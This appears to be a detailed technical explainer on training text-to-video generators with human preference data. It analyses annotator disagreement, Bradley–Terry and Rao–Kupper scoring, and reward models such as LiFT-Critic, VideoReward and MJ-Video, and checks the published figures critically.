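Finally, people may understand the question, watch closely and still prefer different videos. One person may like a stylised look while another wants the video to resemble a photograph. Neither is mistaken, so there is no correct answer that more votes could reveal, and carelessness is the only one of the three causes of disagreement that is noise.

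Agreement between people does not reveal which cause is at work, but the TasteRoute figures allow a rough check. Assume that everyone has the same taste and that each annotator answers at random with probability e. Two annotators then agree whenever neither answers at random, and half the time otherwise:

agreement = ½ + ½(1 − e)²

If people answered at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, agreement would be 90.5%. The agreement of about 84% that Tam and colleagues found for pairs with a rejected video implies a random-answer rate of about 18%. To explain the 57% agreement on clean text-to-video pairs, that rate would have to be 63%. The same annotators are unlikely to have become that much more careless whenever both videos were good.

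The annotators could, however, have been nearly indifferent. Someone who sees little difference between two clips may choose one on a whim, which looks the same as carelessness in the data. Tam and colleagues reduced this problem, but did not remove it, by allowing ties and counting only clear choices. They also found direct but modest evidence of lasting personal taste. On new pairs that divided two annotators, a model trained on each person's earlier choices correctly predicted which clip each preferred 55.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It therefore remains unclear how much of the disagreement reflects stable taste. The cleanest test would be to show people the same pairs again some weeks later and see whether they repeat their choices.

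Video quality researchers have long handled disagreement differently. A panel rates each clip, and the researchers remove people whose ratings stray far from the rest, then average the remaining ratings into a mean opinion score. This works well for questions such as whether compression has visibly damaged a clip, because most people with normal eyesight notice the same damage. Chen and colleagues followed this approach and also rescaled each rater's scores so that strict and lenient raters counted alike.

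Chen and colleagues found that average scores were very stable. With about 70% of the participants included, the rank correlations between the averages were 0.95 to 0.96, where 1 means an identical order. But averages can be stable even when people disagree. If 60% of a population prefer video A and 40% prefer video B, nearly every survey of 1,000 people will put the share preferring A between 57% and 63%.

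Removing outlying raters can discard real preferences. A person who loves grainy, old-fashioned footage will rate many videos differently from everyone else, and a filter based on distance from the average can't distinguish this person from someone who clicks at random. A check for endlessly repeated ratings, such as the one Chen and colleagues used, is safer because it detects inattention rather than unusual opinions. Comparing raters with experts is riskier. It does little harm when the question is whether a handshake looks complete, but on questions of taste it would select people who like what the experts like.

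### The same score for an unsure public and a divided one

The Bradley–Terry model, which turns choices into scores, uses only the share of votes each video receives. If video A gets 60% of the votes against video B, the scores are the same whether everyone is unsure and would pick A six times out of ten, or 60% of people always choose A and 40% always choose B.

| | Everyone is unsure | Two camps |
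|---|---|---|
| Share of votes for A | 60% | 60% |
| Bradley–Terry score gap | 0.405 | 0.405 |
| Two different people agree | 52% | 52% |
| The same person repeats the choice | 52% | 100% |

The score gap is the same in both cases, and so is the chance that two annotators agree (0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52). Researchers can tell the cases apart only by asking the same people again. A dataset with one judgement from each person on each pair cannot show whether 40% of the public barely care which video they get or strongly prefer the losing one.

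The difference matters once a developer trains a generator on the scores. With a weak penalty for moving away from the original model (β = 0.1), a generator that started by making A and B equally often ends up making A about 98% of the time, although only 60% of the votes favored A.

If everyone was unsure, hardly anyone loses much. If there are two camps, people in the larger one get the kind of video they want 98% of the time, up from 50%, while people in the smaller one get it 2% of the time, down from 50%. Across the whole public, the share of people who get their preferred kind rises from 50% to just under 60%.

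How unfair this is depends on whether the same people always lose. The losses are spread out if viewers are in the minority for some prompts and in the majority for others. But a minority that prefers stylised images will lose every time if the majority wants photographic ones for every prompt.

The typical split in TasteRoute is less even than 60/40. If every clean text-to-video pair divided the public in the same proportion, the observed 57% agreement would correspond to a split of about 69/31. With β = 0.1, the generator would then produce the minority's choice about once in 2,600 videos.

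With odds this sensitive, the make-up of the panel can decide which video the generator mostly makes. If professionals always prefer A and other viewers always prefer B, a panel of five professionals and four others favours A by five votes to four. With β = 0.1, the generator then makes A about 90% of the time. If a non-professional replaces one of the professionals, it makes B about 90% of the time. A larger β would reduce this effect, but it would also weaken the training where everyone agrees, for example on removing a deformed hand, because a single β applies to every kind of preference.

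Developers can lose even more information before they fit the scores. When Tam and colleagues built a general ranking from their data, they gave each pair of videos the result that most annotators chose, and dropped 1,119 of 8,181 pairs because no result came out ahead. A two-to-one vote becomes a win for the majority's video. Their method gives unanimous votes more weight, but it still discards the dissenting vote. If a developer did this in the example with two camps and asked enough people about each pair, A would win every time, and the score gap would grow without limit instead of stopping at 0.405.

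Duan and colleagues judged automatic measures more leniently, scoring each one by the share of participants who agreed with its choice between two videos. When participants split 60/40, even the best possible measure earns only 0.6 points, so the score reflects their disagreement.

### Preferences that fit no single score

In the examples so far, a score could at least put the videos in the order that the majority prefers. Sometimes no such order exists. Tam and colleagues describe a request for which three annotators accepted all the videos and each had a different favourite. The favourites came from the generators Grok Imagine, FLUX 3 and LTX 2.5 Fast. A majority preferred Grok to FLUX, FLUX to LTX, and LTX to Grok. With these three favourites, only one set of rankings can produce that circle:

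| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 2 | Grok | FLUX | LTX |
| Annotator 8 | FLUX | LTX | Grok |
| Annotator 3 | LTX | Grok | FLUX |

Each of these people has a consistent order of preference. The circle appears only when their votes are counted together, an effect known as Condorcet's paradox. Scores that matched the majorities would need to satisfy r_Grok > r_FLUX, r_FLUX > r_LTX and r_LTX > r_Grok. The first two imply that r_Grok > r_LTX, which contradicts the third.

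The Bradley–Terry model fails in the same way. Each majority is two votes to one, which corresponds to a score gap of ln 2 = 0.693. The three gaps around the cycle from Grok back to Grok add up to 2.079, but the difference between a video's score and itself must be zero. The model fits the votes best by giving all three videos the same score, which predicts an even split for every pair. A ranking such as Grok, FLUX, LTX agrees with only five of the nine individual votes. A larger reward model wouldn't solve this, because a single score per video can't represent a cycle of preferences.

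Circles can also arise by chance. If three people each ranked three videos at random, their majorities would form a circle one time in 18, or 5.6% of the time. Some of the circles that Tam and colleagues found in 7% of requests may therefore come from people who were nearly indifferent between the videos, rather than from settled tastes. Circles also occur in only a small minority of requests, and even without one, a single score can fail to reflect the preferences of many people.

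Where a circle does reflect real preferences, training on the pooled score does not favour any of the three videos over the others. Their equal scores multiply their probabilities by the same factor, so the generator keeps making them in the same proportions, even though every annotator had a clear favourite.

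## How can human judgements take the place of a formula?

LiFT avoids many of these conflicts by asking people a narrower question. Its annotators graded one generated video at a time on three criteria, rather than choosing between videos, and wrote a reason for each grade. Wang and colleagues trained a reward model on about 10,000 of these judgements and used it to score 40,000 more videos. They trained the generator to imitate the high-scoring videos more than the low-scoring ones. Nobody had to define smooth movement in terms of pixels, but the researchers still made several decisions themselves that affect what the generator learns.

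### Collecting the grades

To produce varied prompts, a program picked one or two subjects from lists of people and animals, then added a place and an action. A language model expanded each combination into a detailed description, and text-to-video models made several videos for each one. Ten students graded the results. Some of them later became co-authors of the paper, and the team paid the others. The guidelines included example videos for every grade:

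| | Good | Normal | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic consistency | Matches the prompt fully | Minor mismatches, but the meaning is clear | Large discrepancies |
| Motion smoothness | Fluid and natural | Slight irregularities or mild jitter | Choppy or erratic |
| Video fidelity | Sharp, natural and realistic | Some blur or slightly wrong colours | Severe blur, wrong colours or obvious artifacts |

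The guidelines are somewhat inconsistent about the first criterion. The grading rules are based on whether the video matches the prompt, but a separate definition is based on whether objects and actions stay logically related from frame to frame. If the prompt is for a dog, a clip of a cat that stays the same throughout would meet the definition but fail under the grading rules. The trained reward model's sample answers mention requested items missing from a video, such as a cashier's black trousers, so the annotators probably followed the grading rules.

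The researchers corrected the data in three stages. First, they removed obvious mistakes, irrelevant answers, and samples with an unclear video or prompt. Next, they split the remaining data in half, trained a reward model on the first half, and used it to grade the second. Where the model's answers closely matched the annotator's, they kept the annotation. Where the two differed significantly, people decided which was correct. They then retrained the model on the corrected second half and used it to check the first half in the same way. Finally, they trained a model on all the corrected data, used it to grade the samples removed at the start, and put those whose new grades passed a human review back into the dataset.

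Rechecking the grades where the model and annotators disagree focuses reviewers on the labels most likely to be wrong, and it probably caught many mistakes. But it can't catch mistakes that the annotator and the model share, and each time a reviewer adopts the model's grade, the dataset becomes easier for a similar model to predict. Suppose the model agrees with the annotators on 80% of the grades, and reviewers adopt its grade in half of the remaining cases. Agreement rises to 90% even though the model hasn't improved. The procedure also assumes that one of two conflicting grades is correct, which is reasonable for a deformed hand but not for a difference in taste.

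The team released the trained reward models and published the data as *LiFT HRA 10K* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2024), so other researchers can examine the grades.

### A reward model that writes reasons

The reward model, LiFT-Critic, is a version of the vision-language model VILA-1.5, with either 13 or 40 billion parameters. An encoder turns the video into tokens, the units that a language model processes. The critic receives these tokens along with the prompt and a question about quality, and learns to write the annotator's answer. Its loss is

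L = −Σ log p(A_i | Q, M, A_1 … A_{i−1})

Here A_i is the i-th token of the answer, Q is the question, and M is the video with its prompt. The loss is small if the critic assigns a high probability to each token of the human answer, given the tokens before it. A correct grade adds 0.69 to the loss if the critic assigns it a probability of 50%, and 0.11 if the probability is 90%.

Wang and colleagues kept the video encoder fixed and trained only a small set of additional weights in the language model. The critic could therefore learn to judge anything the encoder already captured, but training could not fix the encoder's failure to capture some faults.

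One of the critic's answers reads "Bad. The cashier's hand in the video is severely deformed." Only the first of these ten words is the grade, so when the training answers have this form, most of the loss is computed on the explanation. The explanation identifies the hand as the problem. A grade alone would indicate only that something in the clip was wrong, and the critic would need many more examples to learn what.

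To measure the effect of the reasons, the researchers also trained critics on the grades alone. They tested all versions on about 1,000 judgements held out from training. The table shows how often each model gave the same grade as the dataset.

| Model | Semantic consistency | Motion smoothness | Video fidelity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.59% | 67.29% | 71.99% | 69.96% |
| 13B critic, grades only | 80.27% | 77.48% | 82.72% | 80.15% |
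| 13B critic, with reasons | 85.61% | 88.92% | 88.51% | 87.68% |
| 40B critic, grades only | 84.55% | 88.01% | 88.62% | 87.06% |
| 40B critic, with reasons | 90.23% | 94.89% | 95.53% | 93.55% |

Written reasons helped about as much as tripling the model's size. The gains of 7.5 and 6.5 points are well beyond the sampling error for a test of this size.

At least part of this improvement must come from training, where the critic learned from the reasons which details to look for. It doesn't seem to come from reasoning before grading, because in the published examples the critic writes each grade before the reason for it, and a language model can't use words it hasn't written yet. The reason for one criterion could still influence the grade for the next, but semantic consistency is graded first in these examples, and its accuracy also rose by more than five points at both sizes.

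The 93.55% figure is harder to interpret than the gain from reasons. The same ten students gave the test grades, and Wang and colleagues say the correction process covered all the annotated data. If that included the test set, earlier versions of the critic helped determine the answers used to test the final version. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, wasn't trained on these students' standards, so its lower accuracy doesn't show that it is worse at judging videos in general.

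### From grades to a new generator

The main generator in the experiments was CogVideoX-2B, an open diffusion model with about two billion parameters. It generated 40,000 videos, and the critic graded each on three criteria. This produced 120,000 grades, far more than the students had provided. If the critic were as accurate on these videos as on its test set, and its errors on the three criteria were independent, about 18% of the videos would have at least one wrong grade.

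To turn the grades into a reward, the researchers assigned 0.9 to Good, 0.2 to Normal and 0.05 to Bad, and averaged the three numbers. They then trained the generator with a method they call reward-weighted learning:

L = E_syn[−r(x, c) · log p(x|c)] + λ · E_real[−log p(x|c)]

The first average is over the generated videos x and their prompts c, and r is the reward. The second average is over about 20,000 real videos with captions. λ sets the weight of the real videos, and the researchers set it to 1.

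In the first term, r weights each video by its ratings, so one rated Good on all three criteria counts 18 times as much as one rated Bad on all three. Without r, this term would train the generator to imitate its own videos. A diffusion model's exact likelihood is impractical to compute, but its usual squared-error loss can replace −log p. The method is then ordinary training with weighted examples, and it needs neither reinforcement learning nor new videos during training.

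If we leave out the real videos and assume perfect training, the first term has a simple solution. The new generator makes each video with a probability proportional to

p_old(x|c) · r(x, c)

The penalised objective from the first section led to p_ref(x|c) · exp(r(x, c)/β), so the two solutions have the same form, with LiFT's reward in place of the exponential factor. The researchers did not have to choose a separate β, because the ratios between 0.9, 0.2 and 0.05 already determine how strongly the training favours one video over another.

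Rejection sampling is a stricter version of the same method. It gives a video a weight of 1 if all three grades are Good and 0 otherwise, so the generator trains only on videos with three Good grades. This reduces the computation needed for training, but it leaves less data and increases the risk of overfitting, or learning the peculiarities of the few remaining videos. In the experiments, rejection sampling clearly improved CogVideoX-2B but did slightly worse than reward-weighted learning.

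Both methods train the generator only by giving it examples to imitate. In the reward-weighted version, even a video rated Bad on every criterion has a small positive weight, and such videos become rarer only because better ones are weighted more heavily. Liu and colleagues found that direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of a better and a worse video, did better than a reward-weighted method similar to this one. They used a different type of generator and their own preference data, so this wasn't a direct test of LiFT.

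The training data includes real videos because the generator's own clips often change subtly from frame to frame, and training on them alone would reinforce that flaw. Removing the real videos made subject consistency, background consistency and flicker significantly worse.

However, the real videos may also account for some of the improvement credited to human feedback. Each real video has a weight of 1, while the best generated video has a weight of 0.9. If the average reward were 0.5, real videos would make up two thirds of the total weight. None of the paper's comparisons trains the generator on the real videos alone, which would have separated the two effects. A comparison of two critics provides some indirect evidence that the grades mattered. CogVideoX-2B scored higher on all 16 VBench dimensions when the team trained it with the 40B critic than when they used the 13B critic.

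### The formula inside the learned reward

People grade the clips, but they don't set the number assigned to each grade. No annotator compared a clip with one severe fault to a clip with three slight ones, yet their rewards differ. A clip graded Good, Good and Bad gets (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.05)/3 = 0.617, about three times the 0.2 of a clip graded Normal throughout. Even a clip graded Good, Bad and Bad gets 0.333, so a video that matches its prompt but has severe blur and choppy movement gets a higher reward than one with only slight flaws.

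Because of averaging, the severity of a single fault also has little effect on the reward. A clip rated Good on two criteria gets a reward of 0.667 if the third is rated Normal and 0.617 if it is rated Bad.

A developer could just as reasonably assume that a video is only as good as its worst feature and use the lowest of the three numbers as the reward. Suppose a generator makes three kinds of clip for a prompt, in the proportions in the second column below. The other columns follow from the solution above, again without the real videos.

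| Grades | Before training | Average of the grades | Lowest grade | Rejection sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, Good, Good | 20% | 38.7% | 61.0% | 100% |
| Good, Good, Bad | 30% | 39.8% | 5.1% | 0% |
| Normal, Normal, Normal | 50% | 21.5% | 33.9% | 0% |

Every column uses the same human grades. Averaging them, as LiFT does, makes clips with a severe fault more common than before. Using the lowest grade nearly eliminates these clips, and rejection sampling removes them entirely, along with all the clips that have only slight flaws.

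The choice of criteria matters just as much. LiFT does not grade the amount of movement, the composition or whether a scene is interesting, so a dull video can get full marks. The fidelity criterion favours videos that look natural and realistic, so an annotator who followed it closely might have to mark down a deliberately grainy or dreamlike clip, even if the user preferred it.

LiFT therefore replaces only part of the formula. People judge the qualities that are hardest to express in code, such as whether a hand looks deformed or a walk looks natural. A short handwritten formula then combines these judgements and weights the qualities against one another, much like VBench's total score.

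This also limits what LiFT can show about subjective preferences. In discussing limitations, Wang and colleagues call their criteria "three primary objective dimensions" and suggest adding subjective categories, such as artistic style, in future work. They also acknowledge that the generator may inherit biases from the annotations. The experiments mostly address qualities that people recognise but can't easily define, and provide little evidence about what to do when people want different things.

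### How much the videos improved

Wang and colleagues report that, after training with the 40B critic, CogVideoX-2B outperformed the larger CogVideoX-5B on all 16 VBench dimensions. The size of its lead varies a great deal:

| Dimension | 2B before | 2B after | 5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple objects | 69.11 | 79.34 | 70.98 |
| Spatial relationship | 61.78 | 66.04 | 55.94 |
| Subject consistency | 94.58 | 96.82 | 94.84 |
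| Motion smoothness | 97.86 | 98.33 | 97.81 |
| Overall consistency | 27.34 | 27.93 | 27.84 |
| Dynamic degree | 60.22 | 62.85 | 62.78 |
| Human action | 97.34 | 98.44 | 98.40 |

The score for multiple objects, which tests whether all the requested objects appear together, rose a lot. On spatial relationship, the 5B model was already worse than the untrained 2B model, so the trained model's lead over it is less impressive than it looks. The lead in dynamic degree is only 0.07 points. VBench uses about 100 prompts per dimension, so even with ten videos for each prompt, this would be less than one video. With the 13B critic, the trained model beat the 5B model on only 12 of the 16 dimensions, and its overall consistency fell slightly below its level before training.

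But the generator's dynamic degree also rose by 2.6 points, so its gains in smoothness and consistency didn't come from producing stiller videos, which VBench's formulas would have rewarded. LiFT also improved a second generator, T2V-Turbo, on all 16 dimensions, with the largest gain in dynamic degree, from 56.67 to 68.44. The trained CogVideoX-2B also scored higher than both untrained models on all five of VideoScore's criteria, although VideoScore did poorly on newer videos in the UVE test.

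The human study supports a more cautious conclusion. The researchers made videos for 120 prompts and had raters compare the trained 2B model with the original 2B model and with the 5B model. On each criterion, raters picked the better video or declared a tie. The results include the share of prompts for which an option received at least three of six votes. The paper calls this a majority, but three votes are half, and two options can each receive three votes for the same prompt.

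Wang and colleagues report an advantage for the trained model in both comparisons. Against the original 2B model, the highest share in their chart is 49%. Against the 5B model, the shares for a win, a loss and a tie all lie between 23% and 36%, so the trained model can lead by at most 13 points on any criterion. With 120 prompts, two equally good models would show a gap that large by chance roughly one time in 16. The results are consistent with LiFT bringing a small model up to the level of a larger one, but they are much weaker evidence that the small model became better than the larger one.

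The critic ranked the three models much as the human raters did. This adds little independent support, because the training optimized for high grades from this same critic.

### Was LiFT the first?

In their conclusion, Wang and colleagues call LiFT "the first fine-tuning pipeline" for aligning text-to-video models with human preferences. They published the first version of the paper on 6 December 2024 and the third on 5 March 2025. By then, several other groups had used human or learned feedback to train video generators.

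A year earlier, InstructVideo used a reward model for still images, so human preferences shaped its generator even though nobody had judged a video. T2V-Turbo, the second generator in the LiFT experiments, had also been trained on feedback from several reward models before Wang and colleagues began to improve it.

In *Boosting Text-to-Video Generative Model with MLLMs Feedback*, Wu, Huang and Wei replaced human annotators with language models that can process images and video, to save money. The language models made 135,000 preference choices, which the researchers used to train what they called the first general-purpose reward model for text-to-video preferences. This reward model reflects human preferences only to the extent that the language models' choices do.

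Liu and colleagues did use human judgements of whole videos, but their work was published in January 2025, a month after the first version of LiFT. LiFT can therefore reasonably be called first only if "human preferences" means people's judgements of whole generated videos and the method must cover every step from collecting those judgements to training the generator. Its more distinctive contribution was to collect a written reason with every grade, and the gain in the critic's accuracy is the paper's clearest experimental result.

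## How does a reward model learn what people prefer?

LiFT's critic gave the same grade as the dataset in 93.55% of its test judgements. Liu and colleagues then tested it on a different task, choosing which of two videos from newer generators people preferred. It chose correctly 57.26% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The second task is closer to what training requires, because a generator improves by learning which of its own attempts is better. Liu and colleagues built VideoReward, a reward model for this task, and tested its main design choices separately.

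### 182,000 comparisons

The team collected prompts from the internet in eight categories, such as animals, food and vehicles, had the language model GPT-4o expand them, and kept 16,000 prompts. Twelve generators, dating from June 2023 to September 2024, made 108,000 videos for these prompts. The team arranged the videos into 182,000 triplets, each with one prompt and two videos from different generators. The six newest generators supplied 82% of the videos in the triplets, counting a video each time it appears.

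Hired annotators compared the two videos in each pair on visual quality, motion quality and text alignment (how well a video matches its prompt). For each criterion they answered "A wins", "tie" or "B wins". They also rated every video from 1 to 5. Three people judged each pair independently, and a reviewer settled any disagreement. The dataset contains only the final answer to each question, so it doesn't show where the annotators disagreed.

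The criteria are broad. Visual quality covers sharpness, detail and beauty, as well as whether the picture makes sense and whether it contains anything disturbing. Motion quality covers stability, physical plausibility and grace, and the guidelines require annotators to mark down nearly still scenes. Within each criterion, annotators had to weigh these qualities against one another using their own judgment rather than a formula.

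VideoReward builds on Qwen2-VL-2B, a vision-language model with two billion parameters. A small added layer turns the model's internal vectors into three scores. The model receives two frames per second, so a five-second clip becomes ten frames. Sampling at a steady rate improved the motion scores compared with taking a fixed number of frames from every video. But a flicker that begins and ends between two sampled frames cannot affect the scores.

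### Comparisons or ratings

Because the same annotators had given both ratings and comparisons, Liu and colleagues could test which kind of label teaches a reward model more. With ratings, training reduces the squared difference between the predicted score and the annotator's rating. With comparisons, it uses the Bradley–Terry model and reduces

L = −log σ(r_w − r_l)

where r_w is the score of the preferred video and r_l the score of the other one. The network scores each video separately with the same weights. A program then subtracts the scores, computes the loss and adjusts the weights to widen the gap in favour of the preferred video. The loss is 0.69 if the two scores are equal, 0.13 if the preferred video leads by 2, and 2.13 if it trails by 2. No annotator supplies a score for the network to copy. Over many similar pairs, the average loss is lowest when the gap predicts the share of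 annotators who chose each video.

The table shows how often several versions of the model chose the video that annotators preferred on the team's benchmark, excluding pairs the annotators called ties.

| Training method | Visual quality | Motion quality | Text alignment | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 73.61% | 65.56% | 70.95% | 70.16% |
| Comparisons | 77.10% | 73.50% | 71.62% | 72.58% |
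| Comparisons, including ties | 76.31% | 72.40% | 72.12% | 73.39% |
| Comparisons, including ties, with separate score tokens | 75.66% | 74.70% | 72.20% | 73.59% |

Comparisons improved accuracy by eight points on motion but by less than one on text alignment. Liu and colleagues attribute the advantage over ratings to ratings being too coarse. An annotator may give two videos a 4 while still thinking one is better, and the ratings don't record that preference. This probably matters more for judging motion, where the differences can be slight, than for judging whether a requested object is present.

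The benchmark consists of comparisons, which gives some advantage to a model trained on them. Still, the comparison-trained model was also more accurate on held-out data at every training-set size the team tried.

### What a tie teaches

The plain Bradley–Terry model cannot represent a tie, so it is trained only on pairs with a winner. This training does not keep the scores of two equally good videos close together, and Liu and colleagues found that such a model often scored them quite differently. A generator trained on those scores would be optimized for differences that viewers had not seen.

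They therefore used an extension that Rao and Kupper published in 1967. With a = exp(r_A) and b = exp(r_B), its probabilities are

P(A wins) = a / (a + θb)

P(B wins) = b / (b + θa)

P(tie) = (θ² − 1)ab / ((a + θb)(b + θa))

The number θ controls how readily people call a tie. At θ = 1 ties are impossible and the formulas reduce to Bradley–Terry. Liu and colleagues set θ to 5, which gives these probabilities:

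| A's lead in score | A wins | Tie | B wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.004 |

A tie is most likely when two videos have equal scores, so each tie in the training data pulls the two videos' scores together. One video's score must be about 1.53 higher than the other's before a win for that video becomes more likely than a tie.

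Adding ties hardly changed how often the model found the better video in pairs with a winner. But when the test included ties, accuracy rose from 52.33% to 60.52% on visual quality and from 59.43% to 64.64% on motion. In this test, any score gap below a threshold counts as a tie, and the threshold is the one that gives the highest accuracy.

Random scores reach 59.07% on motion quality under this procedure. That can only happen if every pair is counted as a tie, so annotators must have marked about 59% of the pairs as ties. VideoScore, LiFT-Critic and a third model, VisionReward, all scored between 59.03% and 59.05%, no better than labeling every pair a tie. VideoReward reached 66.03%.

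A tie in this dataset can mean that the annotators saw no difference, or that they disagreed until a reviewer chose the middle answer. In both cases, training moves the two videos' scores closer together.

### Keeping the prompt out of the visual scores

In a model like Qwen2-VL, each token can use information only from the tokens before it. A common design reads all the scores from the final token, which comes after both the video and the prompt, so the same video can get a different visual score when paired with a different prompt. Liu and colleagues call this context leakage.

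To prevent this, they placed special tokens for visual and motion quality after the video but before the prompt, so that the prompt cannot affect those scores. They placed the token for text alignment after the prompt. The change raised accuracy on motion by 2.3 points and lowered it on visual quality by 0.65 points, while overall accuracy barely changed, so its main benefit is that a video's visual score stays the same across prompts.

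This design assumes that the quality of a picture or a movement does not depend on what the user asked for. That is reasonable for a deformed hand, but the visual score also penalises grainy 1970s footage when the user asked for it. Similarly, VideoReward's instructions call for a low motion score when a video is largely static, and that score cannot take into account whether the prompt asked for a calm lake at dawn. The text-alignment score can partly make up for this, since it covers style and requested movement.

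VideoScore had a separate score for the amount of motion in a video. Its successor, the reward model VideoScore2 (He et al., 2025), dropped that score because the right amount of motion depends mostly on the prompt.

### Why preferences learned from old videos expire

VideoScore learned from ratings of early generators' videos, most of which were one to three seconds long. Liu and colleagues tested it and other reward models on two sets of human preferences. GenAI-Bench has 1,891 pairs of clips, mostly from early generators and about two seconds long. VideoGen-RewardBench, which they built, has 26,457 pairs of four- to six-second clips from twelve generators that appeared after OpenAI introduced Sora in early 2024. The table gives accuracy with ties excluded.

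| Reward model | Older videos | Newer videos |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 49.84% | 50.30% |
| VideoScore | 71.69% | 50.22% |
| LiFT-Critic | 58.39% | 57.26% |
| VisionReward | 72.41% | 67.59% |
| VideoReward | 72.89% | 73.59% |

VideoScore was among the better models on older videos but no better than chance on newer ones. This could happen even if people's tastes stayed the same. For example, if flicker determined 80% of people's choices among older videos, a reward model that had learned to detect only flicker would be 90% accurate, because it would get those pairs right and half of the rest by chance. If flicker determined only 5% of choices among newer videos, the same model's accuracy would fall to 52.5%.

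Liu and colleagues suggest a similar explanation. A model trained on short, blurry clips may miss fine detail and longer movements, and may too heavily penalise glitches that newer generators have largely overcome. The two benchmarks also used different annotators, so some of VideoScore's decline may come from differences in their standards.

LiFT-Critic's figures are low partly because its grades are coarse. It gives one of three grades on each criterion, so the average can take only seven values. Many pairs therefore tie, and the evaluation broke ties at random. If half the pairs had tied, an overall accuracy of 57.26% would mean about 64.5% on the rest.

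VideoReward's lead also needs qualification. The benchmark's annotators judged the same three criteria as the people who labelled VideoReward's training data, and the same team directed both groups, while the competing models had learned other standards. On the older videos, Liu and colleagues used only VideoReward's text-alignment score, because those videos looked and moved so differently from its training data. Its 72.89% therefore doesn't show that its visual and motion scores work across generations of video models.

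By 2026, VideoReward was one of the older reward models. *Through the PRISM* (Wu, Po and colleagues, 2026) introduced VLRM-Bench, a test of 1,440 video pairs from more recent generators such as Wan 2.2. These videos contain fewer severe failures than older ones, so the two in a pair often differ only slightly. The table compares the models' accuracy on finished videos, excluding ties. UnifiedReward is another reward model built on a vision-language model, and PRISM is the team's own reward model.

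| Reward model | VideoGen-RewardBench | VLRM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| VideoReward | 72.38% | 69.29% |
| UnifiedReward | 77.38% | 67.81% |
| VideoScore2 | 58.27% | 56.78% |
| PRISM, largest version | 74.12% | 78.78% |

With this many pairs, chance can easily produce a two-point difference, so VideoScore2's decline means little. UnifiedReward clearly declined, by almost ten points, and VideoReward's three-point decline is probably real. PRISM did better on the newer benchmark, but it had trained on 26,391 pairs from the same collection as that benchmark. Each team's model beat its competitors on the benchmark that team had built.

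A developer who relies on a reward model therefore needs new human comparisons as generators improve, including through preference training itself.

### How much each quality should count

VideoReward puts its three scores on a common scale and takes their unweighted average as the overall score. This fixed formula, rather than the 182,000 comparisons the team collected, sets the trade-off between a beautiful picture and natural movement.

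VisionReward learns that trade-off from people. According to Liu and colleagues, it answers 64 yes-or-no questions about a video, counts each yes as 1 and each no as 0, and takes a weighted average. Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *MJ-VIDEO* that a simple regression fits the weights to people's general preferences. This is a learned version of fitting weights to VBench's dimensions. A developer can see which answers lowered a score, which is an advantage over a single number from a large network. But the weights are the same for every video, so a "no" to a question about hands would lower the score as much for a distant crowd as for a close-up of a pianist.

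Tong and colleagues argue that the weights should change with the request. In their view coherence matters more in a sports video, and safety matters more in a cartoon. Their reward model, MJ-Video, scores 28 criteria in five groups: match with the prompt, safety, fineness of detail, coherence, and fairness in how it shows different groups of people. Its overall score is

S = Σ_i w_i · Σ_t v_t · f_t

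Here f_t is the score on criterion t, v_t is the weight of that criterion within its group, and w_i is the weight of group i. The weights within each group add up to 1, and so do the weights of the five groups. Small networks recompute all the weights for each video and prompt.

Suppose a video scores 0.9 on coherence and 0.4 on safety, and the other groups have no weight. If coherence has a weight of 0.8 and safety has a weight of 0.2, the total is 0.80. If the weights are reversed, the total is 0.50. The weights depend on the video as well as the prompt, so two videos for the same prompt can have different weights. The formula doesn't prevent a clip with poor coherence from getting a low weight on coherence.

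For training, annotators graded both videos on every criterion, then chose the better one for each group of criteria and overall. On the researchers' own test set, MJ-Video chose the preferred video 68.75% of the time, compared with 58.47% for VideoScore. The sample may have been small, because the results for VideoScore and several other models correspond to whole numbers of pairs out of 118, although the test set has 1,085. On GenAI-Bench, MJ-Video led VideoScore by only about one point, 70.28% to 69.14%.

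Tong and colleagues also removed the layer that weights the groups, and accuracy fell by about five points on average across three datasets. But the simplified model predicted an overall score directly, without the 28 criteria, so the experiment supports breaking a judgement into parts but doesn't show that changing weights work better than fixed ones. MJ-Video's weights also don't depend on who is watching, so two people who ask for the same video get the same trade-off.

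For PRISM, Wu and colleagues had annotators compare videos on visual quality, motion and match with the prompt, and kept a pair only if no criterion contradicted another. For example, they discarded any pair in which one video looked better and the other moved better. This makes the remaining labels more reliable, but they contain no information about how much visual quality people would give up for better motion.

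### AI models as annotators

Several teams have handed part of the annotators' work to AI models. For their 2024 dataset of 135,000 preferences, Wu and colleagues had GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, rate four videos per prompt on a scale of 1 to 5, both for quality and for how well they followed the prompt. They then averaged the ratings and ranked the videos to obtain preference pairs.

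To check this method, the researchers compared GPT-4V's judgements of how well videos matched their prompts with existing human judgements. The two agreed 69.65% of the time. Earlier studies had reported that qualified annotators agree with each other about 70% of the time, so the researchers considered GPT-4V reliable.

The comparison covers only single labels. Suppose every pair has a correct answer, and people make mistakes independently and equally often. If two people agree 70% of the time, each is right about 82% of the time, and GPT-4V would be right about 81% of the time. A majority of three such people would be right 91% of the time. Asking GPT-4V three times would probably help much less, because it tends to repeat its mistakes. A reward model can also learn a repeated mistake as if it were a preference.

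The labels nevertheless worked well in training. On average across three sets of human preferences, a reward model trained only on GPT-4V's labels was right 66.4% of the time. The same model reached 65.8% when trained only on human labels and 67.5% when trained on both. The best reward model for still images reached 59.9%. GPT-4V's dataset was larger than the human ones, so these results don't show that one GPT-4V label is as useful as one human label. The generators were also early ones, and their faults were often obvious.

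VideoScore2 uses AI models to write the reasons for a video's scores. Annotators rated each video on three criteria and wrote short comments, such as a note that the brightness was unstable. Anthropic's Claude-4-Sonnet received the comments and some frames, but not the ratings. It wrote an analysis, usually of 200 to 600 words, and gave its own scores.

He and colleagues used the human score as the training target if it was within one point of the AI model's score. If the two differed by two points, they used the average, and if the gap was larger, they had the AI model score the video again. In a check of 14,853 scores, the AI model matched the human score exactly in 32% of cases, was one point off in 52%, and was two points off in 14%. A second AI model then edited the analyses to fit the final scores, for example by changing "slight blur" to "noticeable blur".

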